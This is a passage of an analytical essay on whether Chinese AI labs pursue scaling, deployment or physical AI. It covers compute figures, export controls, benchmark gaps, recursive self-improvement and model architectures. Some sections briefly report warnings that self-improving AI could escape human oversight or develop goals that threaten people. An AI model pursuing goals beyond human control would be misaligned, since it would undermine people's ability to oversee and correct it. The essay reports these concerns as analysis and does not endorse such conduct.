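| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 72 | 72 | 18 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 397 | 17 | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 | 32 | 23 | 4.4 |
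| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 |

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) give the figures for those two models. The K3 sizes come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which also reports that K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Alibaba puts both sizes in the names of its recent Qwen models, as in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the full label in the benchmark paper *J-tau* (2026). The remaining figures are the developers' own.

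DeepSeek's pretraining compute rose more than ninefold in about two years, and Z.ai's rose by half between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. The number of active parameters in Moonshot's models more than tripled in a year. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on no more text than K2, the run would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These firms are scaling their models, data and compute together.

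Alibaba, by contrast, cut the training compute of its open models by about 40 per cent when it replaced Qwen2.5 with a mixture of experts, even though it tripled the total number of parameters and doubled the training data. Qwen2.5 runs every parameter for every token, while a mixture of experts runs only some of them. Qwen3.5 runs fewer still. This is evidence against the scarcity argument, since Alibaba has one of the largest chip supplies of any Chinese firm. The evidence is incomplete, though, because Alibaba does not release its largest models for download, including Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. It has published much less about how it trained that model, so outsiders cannot tell whether its biggest training runs are growing.

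American companies mostly keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model built on V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. Because the o1 figure is a guess, the tenfold difference is only suggestive.

Pretraining also takes up a shrinking share of compute. Qian cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that pretraining took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7 per cent by late 2026. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, would rise from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match an American pretraining run and still fall far behind in the stage that now uses the most compute.

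### What the lab leaders say

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua and Z.ai held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. The speakers included Tang Jie, Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin, Alibaba's Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang, and Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead AI research at Tencent.

Tang said that Z.ai would "probably keep scaling" in 2026. He distinguished this from "scaling the unknown", meaning the search for new methods, and said that today's models lack memory and continual learning. He wants to build both for large models, so the new methods would supplement scaling. Yang discussed how to get more out of each training token. His team had roughly doubled what a model learns per token by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Since good text is limited, a lab whose models learn twice as much from each token can keep scaling for longer.

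Moonshot has since made its ambition to scale explicit. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, describes a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and says that Kimi models were the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that pretraining has to catch up first, and that labs must then advance pretraining and the later stages together. The announcement is advertising, but K3's size supports its claim of a push to scale.

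Alibaba's Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu) told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty. He expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to forecast demand for it, but the company also has the money to act on his forecast.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek speaks in public much less often. The best record of his views is the transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, which leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected answers from an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed. In the translation he says, "I currently see no ceiling to the scaling of language models,"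 and he sees none at China's present level or at America's.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a reading of the leaked minutes, reports that Liang also called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence. He expects DeepSeek to work on robots eventually, but only after AI can improve itself and help solve the problems of acting in the physical world. Hannas and colleagues, by contrast, see a body as one of the routes to general AI.

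He also complained that China has too many companies building basic models, that "every player does the same thing", and that this spreads resources thin. Liang would benefit from fewer competitors, but if he is right, the leading Chinese firms differ less than they would if they were pursuing many paths, and their main inefficiency is duplication.

DeepSeek followed the meeting with a recruitment drive. On 25 June 2026 it announced that it would "at least double the size of every department" (Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*) and declared that humanity was "on the eve of AGI". According to Qian, it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. It could afford to expand because it had just completed its first outside funding round, which reached 50 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion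 Funding Round* (2026). The drive shows that DeepSeek wants to grow, but hiring people is easier than obtaining chips. Semafor reports that Z.ai planned to spend the proceeds of its domestic share listing on AGI.

### Whether scarcity narrows research

Liang does not think scaling is enough. He thinks most about continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after training ends, though he admits that nobody has found a method that works. He told investors that this kind of exploration needs ideas and very few chips, so he sees no conflict between it and building bigger models.

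Lin described the opposite experience. At AGI-Next he said that American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while in China "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". If he is right, chip scarcity makes Chinese firms less adventurous, because serving customers takes the hardware that researchers would use for risky experiments. Epoch AI's account of how labs use compute supports Lin's view. Most of it goes to experiments, partly because a new algorithm has to work at large scale before anyone can rely on it, so testing an idea can take a lot of compute.

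Yao's third explanation was that Chinese researchers "still prefer to work on safer problems". He said pretraining counts as safe because others have shown that it works, while people asked to explore long-term memory or continual learning do not know whether it can be done. He attributed this preference to the economic and business environment and to culture, and thought China needed more people willing to take very risky bets.

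Yao's remark contradicts Hannas and colleagues almost directly. They see American research as concentrated on one approach and Chinese research as spread across several. Yao, who has worked in both countries, thinks Americans are readier to take a risk on a new method. He was talking about companies and had little reason to consider brain-inspired work at state institutes. His explanation also weakens the scarcity argument a little, because if culture and business conditions make researchers cautious, more chips alone will not change that.

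### How short of chips the labs are

The US export controls of October 2022 limited how fast chips sold to China could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The US government banned H800 sales to China a year after the first controls. In late 2025 it approved sales of the more powerful H200, but the Chinese government reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Some of the shortage since then may therefore have been China's own choice.

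Huawei makes the leading domestic alternative, the Ascend line. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July repeatedly put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones. One rated them "less than H100", a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Adapting a model to Ascend chips also takes engineers' time. Frontier training in China therefore still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese labs access through partners abroad.

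Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining many of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend processors so that they work as one computer. Graylin thinks this is an expensive but workable way to speed up training, but much less effective at cutting the cost of each token that a finished model produces. The gap in chips may last for years, since his Chinese contacts thought China was roughly five years from having usable extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

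Estimates of the compute gap vary with what they compare. At AGI-Next, Lin said that American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance recorded in Epoch's separate database of large computing clusters worldwide, and China had about 15 per cent, a ratio of only about five to one.

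These figures are compatible. The cluster data include Chinese platform companies, which have far more hardware than start-up labs such as MiniMax and Z.ai. The database also covers only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese clusters may be harder to find. Lin was speaking off the cuff at a conference, and the top of his range looks too high for the two countries as a whole. A tenfold gap between a leading American lab and a Chinese start-up is well supported.

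Epoch AI also considers whether a lab could make up for a tenfold compute shortage with better methods. The lab could try to invent better algorithms faster than rivals with more compute. DeepSeek has invented several, but labs with more compute can test more ideas, and some improvements help more in larger runs. The lab could also copy other labs' methods. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. But the leaders can also learn from what Chinese labs publish, and a lab that copies a method still needs its own training run, which might take three months.

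The most promising shortcut is distillation, which needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude. The method works less well as the student model shrinks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while Qwen models distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but not close it, and admits that the evidence is thin. If the guess is right, Chinese firms cannot fully make up for a lack of hardware through distillation.

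### The gap in capability

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In its April essay, it described the lag as roughly constant and guessed that the compute gap had not changed much either. This fits the scarcity argument but does not prove that the compute gap causes the lag. Qian writes that the index still shows China nowhere close to catching up.

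DeepSeek's own, more favorable estimate put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best American models, based on standard reasoning tests. But Chinese labs do best on those tests, and developers choose their own comparisons. DeepSeek conceded that V4-Pro still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on broad knowledge.

The latest detailed comparison is Moonshot's, from July 2026. Moonshot says K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The results vary considerably by test. On Terminal-Bench, which tests using a computer through typed commands, K3 scored 88.3, ahead of Fable 5 at 84.6 and just behind Sol at 88.8.

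K3 scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, while the American models Fable 5 and Sol scored 35 and 39. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

Moonshot ran some of these tests itself and used different supporting software for different models, so small differences mean little. An outside firm, Artificial Analysis, scored Fable 5 at 1,760 and K3 at 1,668 on GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional tasks. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. American firms have released newer models since July, so the gap in October is probably wider than these figures suggest.

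Public tests may also overstate how well Chinese models compare with American ones. Tang warned at AGI-Next that the gap "might still be widening", because American companies keep many of their models closed while Chinese companies publish theirs. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao thought catching up in three to five years was realistic, but named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical hurdle.

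### What the labs do when chips arrive

If a shortage of chips is what holds the leading labs back, they should train larger models whenever they get more chips. A lab that had chosen a different route would use the new chips for something else, or would seek them less eagerly.

Moonshot offers the clearest support for this view. Triolo reports an allegation that it gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Moonshot says that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into intelligence. It could have used that gain to build a K2-class model with less compute, but instead it built K3 with more than three times K2's active size. It released the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

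K3's price also supports this case, because Moonshot moved towards the expensive end of the market when it had the means. R1 was known for being cheap, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not offer K3 as a discount substitute. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but much more than slightly weaker models such as GLM-5.2.

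DeepSeek's case is less clear. The leaked minutes suggest that Huawei allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies bought. Liang reportedly said that those rivals needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. If the minutes are accurate, the purchase is poor evidence about scaling, since DeepSeek made it mainly for another reason. Z.ai has gone further and trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips. That shows the chips can be used to train such a model, but not that they allowed Z.ai to train a larger one than it otherwise could have.

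Companies may also use new chips to serve customers. Lin's complaint about delivery suggests that a platform company with more hardware would first relieve its overloaded services. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move work to Huawei chips in stages, starting with running finished models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would keep their main pretraining on Nvidia until the Ascend 950 proved reliable or Nvidia's supply became too risky. Measuring only the size of the next pretrained model would miss most of this, including any growth in reinforcement learning.

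Chinese labs are short of labelled data as well as chips. When an investor asked about post-training, Liang said that the gap with America was mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that the limit on catching up was time, not money or chips. He said about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and he expected Chinese firms to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

Another reply is that scarcity caused the present differences but they will outlast it. Graylin summarises the argument of critics of the export controls, who say that Chinese firms have responded with training abroad, giant clusters and more efficient algorithms. They add that successful workarounds become permanent, while Washington can change its rules at any time. Graylin agrees that adaptation is "now institutionalized". Liang argues similarly about costs, saying that American labs never learn to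 economise because they do not have to.

Some of these habits will probably last. Engineers who have learned to make a model run on Huawei's chips have little reason to forget how, and a firm that can serve a model cheaply will keep doing so. But these are ways of making large models more efficient, and K3 shows that a lab can use them in a bigger training run. None of these firms has abandoned large models, so scarcity has not led any of them to a different route to general AI.

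The full Atlas 950 system is due in the last quarter of 2026, and Triolo expects Chinese developers to have more domestic clusters by the end of the year, along with better access to Nvidia hardware abroad. The models of 2027 will be a clearer test of whether the labs scale as far as their chips allow, because they will reflect how much of this computing power the labs use for training rather than for serving customers.

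## The case that China is aiming at deployment and physical AI instead

Hannas and colleagues disagree about China's methods with the analysts who stress the chip shortage, but both groups think China's leading organisations want general AI. Other analysts question this and think China mainly wants AI that is cheap, widely used and built into machines. They add that the Chinese scientists who do want general AI expect it to come from contact with the physical world, while American laboratories expect it to come from software.

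### Efficiency, adoption and physical integration

Brookings published the simplest version of this argument in 2026. American technology firms are pursuing AGI, and four of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, announced $650 billion of AI spending for that year. Chinese developers also want world-class models, but Brookings thinks they compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, and calls this "a fundamentally different bet".

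Its example of efficiency, besides sparse attention, is quantisation, which lets Alibaba halve the memory its Qwen models need with no loss of performance. A smaller model may then run on a phone or laptop. To increase adoption, Chinese firms give their models away and charge for cloud services and support. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service. Physical integration includes robotaxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots and a phone by ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant operates other apps for the phone's owner.

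Most of this concerns products, and a firm can do all of it with a scaled model. Quantisation makes a model more efficient, free downloads help win customers, and the ByteDance phone puts a large model to use. Brookings argues that firms would rather sell a good model widely than pay for the best one. That is a claim about what firms want, and it is little evidence about their research routes.

Chinese AI start-ups may focus on deployment partly for financial reasons. In *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, the Beijing technology analyst Poe Zhao (2026) puts private investment in AI start-ups in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Chinese consumers also expect chatbots to be free, and annual software spending per employed person is roughly $2,284 in the United States and $84 in China. Chinese start-ups therefore need paying customers early,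 and they often find them among institutions that want a finished service rather than just access to a model. Zhao reports that 67 per cent of Chinese industrial firms have put AI into production, about twice the American share.

Zhao's explanation is about start-ups, and he says that ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing scale. Low earnings from text models at home can also give a firm good reason to scale, even if it cares only about adoption. Graylin and colleagues report that, because of those low earnings, foreign demand now drives the Chinese labs' growth. Foreign customers can buy American models instead, so a lab that depends on them has to stay near the frontier.

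### A loop through the physical world

According to Qian, many Chinese scientists and founders want to go beyond deployment and build general AI, which they expect a machine to reach by acting, observing the results and learning from them.

In the loop, a multimodal model perceives the surroundings, and a world model predicts how they would change after each action the system might take. A robot carries out an action and records the outcome. Training then adjusts the model based on that outcome, and the loop repeats. Unlike a reasoning model, which searches through steps written in words, a world model searches through states of the world, such as where a cup will be if a gripper pushes it to the left.

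Zhang Peng of Z.ai describes the whole loop: a "brain" later gets hands and feet, and the robot's results serve as a signal for reinforcement learning. BAAI stresses prediction and thinks the industry is moving from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, regards interacting with people in physical surroundings as the key ability for AGI.

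Zhang Bo, who directs Tsinghua University's AI institute, expects language models to interact with people first, then software agents with virtual worlds, and finally robots with the physical world. He criticizes most AI research for modeling reasoning or perception separately from a body that acts. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also places physical interaction in the final stage, when AI can learn actively from the world.

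Alibaba's Wu Yongming argues that AI needs to learn from the physical world as well as from stored data. Stored data, however vast, holds only what people have already expressed, so he thinks a system that learns from nothing else cannot improve itself indefinitely. He expects AI working in the physical world to go on to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data pipelines and upgrade its own architecture.

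Qian put the loop together from statements like these, and several of the people she quotes endorse only part of it. She says there is no consensus path. Z.ai treats coding agents as central and has only begun to invest in physical AI. MiniMax has long emphasised multimodal models. Andrew Yao thinks robots are essential, but also that large models will remain the foundation for everything that follows. In most versions, the loop therefore adds to a large model rather than replacing it.

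A reader who commented on Qian's essay at ChinaTalk thought it hadn't shown that China has a national path, because many researchers may talk about robots and world models without a settled plan steering capital and research. The reader also doubted that very capable systems need the physical world, since simulations, software tools and automated research might be enough to produce them. Nobody has the evidence yet to settle that second question.

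### The American loop in software

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without human help, is the dominant idea in American laboratories. A model writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor, the successor does both better, and the cycle speeds up. The mathematician Jack Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the runaway version in 1965 (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described such a cycle in January 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as his target for an AI that builds its own successor.

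In the software loop, an experiment takes as long as the computers need, and more chips allow more experiments at once. The physical loop also needs machines, places to use them and people to look after them, because a robot has to move real objects in real time. American executives often talk of closing their loop in months. Qian expects the Chinese loop to take far longer, and thinks its supporters accept this.

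She may overstate the national contrast. By her own account, Google DeepMind and the American company World Labs are building world models too. But Chinese researchers rarely present coding as the one ability that will lead to the others, whereas many in Silicon Valley do.

### Conviction or convenience

Qian's explanation for the difference starts with chips. If general AI comes from automated software research, a country short of chips will probably reach it second. If it comes from experience of the physical world, factories and robots matter more, and a longer timetable gives China's chip industry time to improve. Chinese researchers and founders therefore have a strong incentive to believe the second theory. Qian thinks the chip shortage, official interest in deployment and sincere belief developed together. She makes the same point about the United States, where chips are plentiful,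 manufacturing is weaker and software looks like the obvious route.

Focusing on deployment and physical AI may not free China from its chip problem, however. Graylin and colleagues found that China's advantage in robot hardware and supply chains is durable. Software and training hold the robots back, and these are the parts most exposed to limits on compute. Developers need chips to train a robot's "brain" and to retrain it each time the robots send back results.

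Some Chinese scientists were interested in physical AI before the export controls of October 2022, so their interest cannot have begun as a response to the controls. Zhang Bo began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, and CSET notes in its Wuhan report that by 2021 Beijing scientists were proposing agents that interact with natural environments, as a supplement to big static models. It is harder to be sure that company leaders are speaking from conviction. Qian concedes that Zhang Peng gave his account of the loop in an interview shortly before Z.ai's share listing.

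Chip scarcity alone seems a poor explanation for Chinese labs' interest in physical AI. ByteDance and Tencent, which have far more hardware than the start-ups, have invested more heavily in world models, while DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots and Liang Wenfeng has called world models "irrelevant". If scarcity were the main reason, the labs with the fewest chips should be the most interested. Rich companies can afford to try more things, though, so the investments do not prove that ByteDance and Tencent are sincere about physical AI.

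According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. They would have little reason to say so if they really thought compute was secondary. Moonshot did not treat compute as secondary either when it used its efficiency gains to build the much larger K3. Some senior scientists seem to believe the physical theory sincerely, while the companies with the most capable models seem to treat it as one interest among several.

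### Self-improvement at Chinese labs

Qian herself provides some of the best evidence against a clean contrast. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how its agents use tools in real tasks and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days without human direction.

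MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of the new code its programmers accepted into the company's software. Its Chinese peers regard it as a purely commercial firm with no AGI ambitions. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent. Qian does not think they were hiding anything. Automating coding saves a company money whatever it believes about AGI, so a lab can do much the same work as Anthropic and describe it as adoption.

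Both claims come from the organisations themselves, and neither amounts to RSI. Qian does not say how many of the 100 new architectures beat existing designs. An AI can also write most of the code while people decide which experiments to run.

Chinese labs soon began talking publicly about self-improvement. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told officials and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. According to Chow, she said there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to it. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies released *The Last AI Built by Humans*, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The paper ranks systems on five levels, from those that people mostly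 develop to those that improve the way they improve themselves.

Attempts to have AI improve itself have produced small results so far. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an AI system called A-Evolve-Training that tested different training techniques on a model with 30 billion parameters, using what it learned in each round to plan the next. After four rounds, the model's scores had risen modestly. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

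The Chinese paper also complicates the explanation from scarcity. It presents self-improvement as a possible way to control the rising cost of developing models, though it notes that self-improvement could itself take enormous computing power. A chip shortage can therefore push researchers towards self-improvement as easily as away from it.

By November, leaders at Z.ai openly supported the software loop, although the company's chief executive had given Qian her clearest statement of the physical one. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie called RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls RSI "a very plain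 idea". Qian was right that Chinese labs were working on RSI quietly in early 2026, but by the end of the year the largest of them were competing over it in public.

### Whether Beijing and the labs believe in AGI

Until recently, many American commentators said that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and that it matters more than almost anything else. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists that September and found less certainty.

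Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace still thinks the description fits China's leaders. He told Thompson that Americans judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer, while Xi Jinping sees AI as something that will help many industries. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious". She notes that in April 2025 the engineer Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks AGI requires a machine that can sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. But the state also has many nearer-term goals for AI, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has said that China's concern is practical development.

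The Jamestown Foundation took the opposite view in 2025, arguing that Beijing sees controlling general intelligence and spreading AI through the economy as mutually reinforcing goals. That is possible, but the claim is hard to test, because every factory that adopts AI would then count as evidence of interest in AGI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns that Western readers make a related mistake when they treat the ambitions in central policy documents as capabilities.

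Official language did change in the autumn of 2026. An AI safety framework that China released in September warned of a "self-accelerating trend" that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But a government can fear such an AI without trying to build one, and the article may express only the journal's view.

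The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that heavy spending on AI has brought few efficiency gains outside the technology sector. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports his criticism of the American term "super intelligence".

The case is weaker for the labs. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" for thinking Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and RSI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and other labs discuss RSI on shareholder calls. The Wire China also calls the "not AGI-pilled" view a misconception, and attributes it to analysts reading too much into Beijing's focus on deployment.

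A company's statements about AGI are weak evidence that it is pursuing it. Another reader of Qian's essay thought that AGI was a buzzword at many Chinese companies and that few of their employees had any real notion of it. Liang has given stronger evidence than most founders, since the South China Morning Post reported in June 2026 that he had put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's funding round.

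Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by AGI. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Under that definition, a lab doesn't have to choose between deployment and AGI, because a system that can do more kinds of work is both more useful and closer to AGI. The belief that AI will go on to far surpass people seems rarer in China, and jacquesthibs describes the companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A company with that outlook has good reason to want a better model, but less reason to stake everything on building it first.

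## Whether the labs' new architectures replace scaling or make it cheaper

A new model design can replace scaling or help a lab do more of it, and people cite Chinese designs as evidence of both. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, technical commentators attributed the model's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning and the ingenuity of DeepSeek's engineers under the export controls, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Hannas and colleagues took the low cost as a hint that China might have other routes to general AI. Epoch AI lists better algorithms as one way a lab with few chips can stay close to rivals that use the same method.

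The labs' papers help decide between these views because they explain how each design works and what the engineers wanted from it. The five most important changes are mixture of experts, sparse attention, linear attention, the Muon optimiser and new kinds of residual connection. All five build on the transformer, the type of network behind nearly every large language model.

### Running part of the model

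A transformer is a stack of layers; DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 61. In each layer, an attention step lets each token take in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, so they are the obvious place to reduce computation. A mixture of experts replaces each of these networks with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits the current token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Every layer of V4-Pro has 384 experts, six of which run for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

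DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, shows how much arithmetic this avoids. V3 has 671 billion parameters, runs 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the run took

$$6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If all 671 billion parameters had run for every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 18 times as many. V4-Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. With all its parameters active, it would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as many.

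These ratios overstate the saving. A model that ran all 671 billion parameters for every token would be better than V3, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary model as good as V3. That model would have considerably fewer than 671 billion parameters, so the true saving is well below a factor of 18.

Idle experts also take up memory, and a big model's experts sit on many different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer. This was a problem for Chinese labs, whose H800 chips had slow connections. In V4, DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip computes with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of connection speed then supports 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing, and that faster connections than this help little. The method made the trained model run 1.5 to 1.73 times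 as fast on ordinary work, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Mixtures of experts are also harder to train. V4's loss jumped repeatedly, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to select the experts with a slightly older copy of the model. This adds about 20 per cent to training time while it is on, so DeepSeek turned it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the remedy works.

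### Attending to selected tokens

In full attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to average the values. It keeps the old keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them. When a text doubles in length, there are twice as many tokens and the model compares each with twice as many earlier ones, so the computation quadruples and the cache doubles.

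Sparse attention puts a cheap search in front of this process. In the version that Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe, the model divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small index scores all the earlier tokens and keeps the 16 blocks with the best scores, which makes 2,048 tokens. Ordinary attention then runs on those tokens alone. For a text of $N$ tokens, the operations in one layer are

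$$F_{\text{full}} = 2HdN^2 \qquad\qquad F_{\text{sparse}} = GeN^2 + 4HdNS$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, which are sets of queries working in parallel (64 in their model), $d$ is the length of each head's lists (128), and $S$ is the number of selected tokens (2,048). The term $GeN^2$ is the work of selecting those tokens, where $G$ is the number of groups of heads (4), each of which makes its own selection, and $e$ is the length of the index's lists. Setting $e$ to 128 reproduces the 28.4-fold reduction that Lai and colleagues report for a million tokens. Dividing by $N$ gives the average work per token.

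| Text length (tokens) | Full attention (million operations per token) | Selecting blocks | Attending to the selected tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 2,097 | 66 | 67 | 16-fold |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 537 | 67 | 28-fold |

At 128,000 tokens, attending only to 2,048 selected tokens reduces attention computation by a factor of 16. With full attention, each token attends to an average of 64,000 earlier tokens, so the factor would be about 31 if selection took no computation. But selection takes almost as much computation as attending to the selected tokens, and at a million tokens it accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining computation. The index used for selection still has to score every earlier token, so computation still grows with the square of the length, and with these settings the reduction can never exceed a factor of 32.

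The measured speed-up is smaller. On H800 chips with a million tokens of text, MiniMax's model read its input 14.2 times as fast and wrote its output 7.6 times as fast. Lai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the work of building the index, gathering scattered data and sharing an uneven load between processors.

To test how sparse attention affects quality, Lai and colleagues trained a model of 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video, once with full attention and once with sparse attention. The sparse model was about level, with 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 66.6 against 67.7 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. It did better on most of the image and video tests. A third model, which switched to sparse attention late in training, did worse, scoring 73.7 against 76.2 on school mathematics problems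 and 71.4 against 75.0 on reading charts. After extra training on long texts, it still scored 32.5 against 34.6 at finding and ranking relevant passages in 128,000 tokens. Lai and colleagues name this retrieval gap as the next thing to fix.

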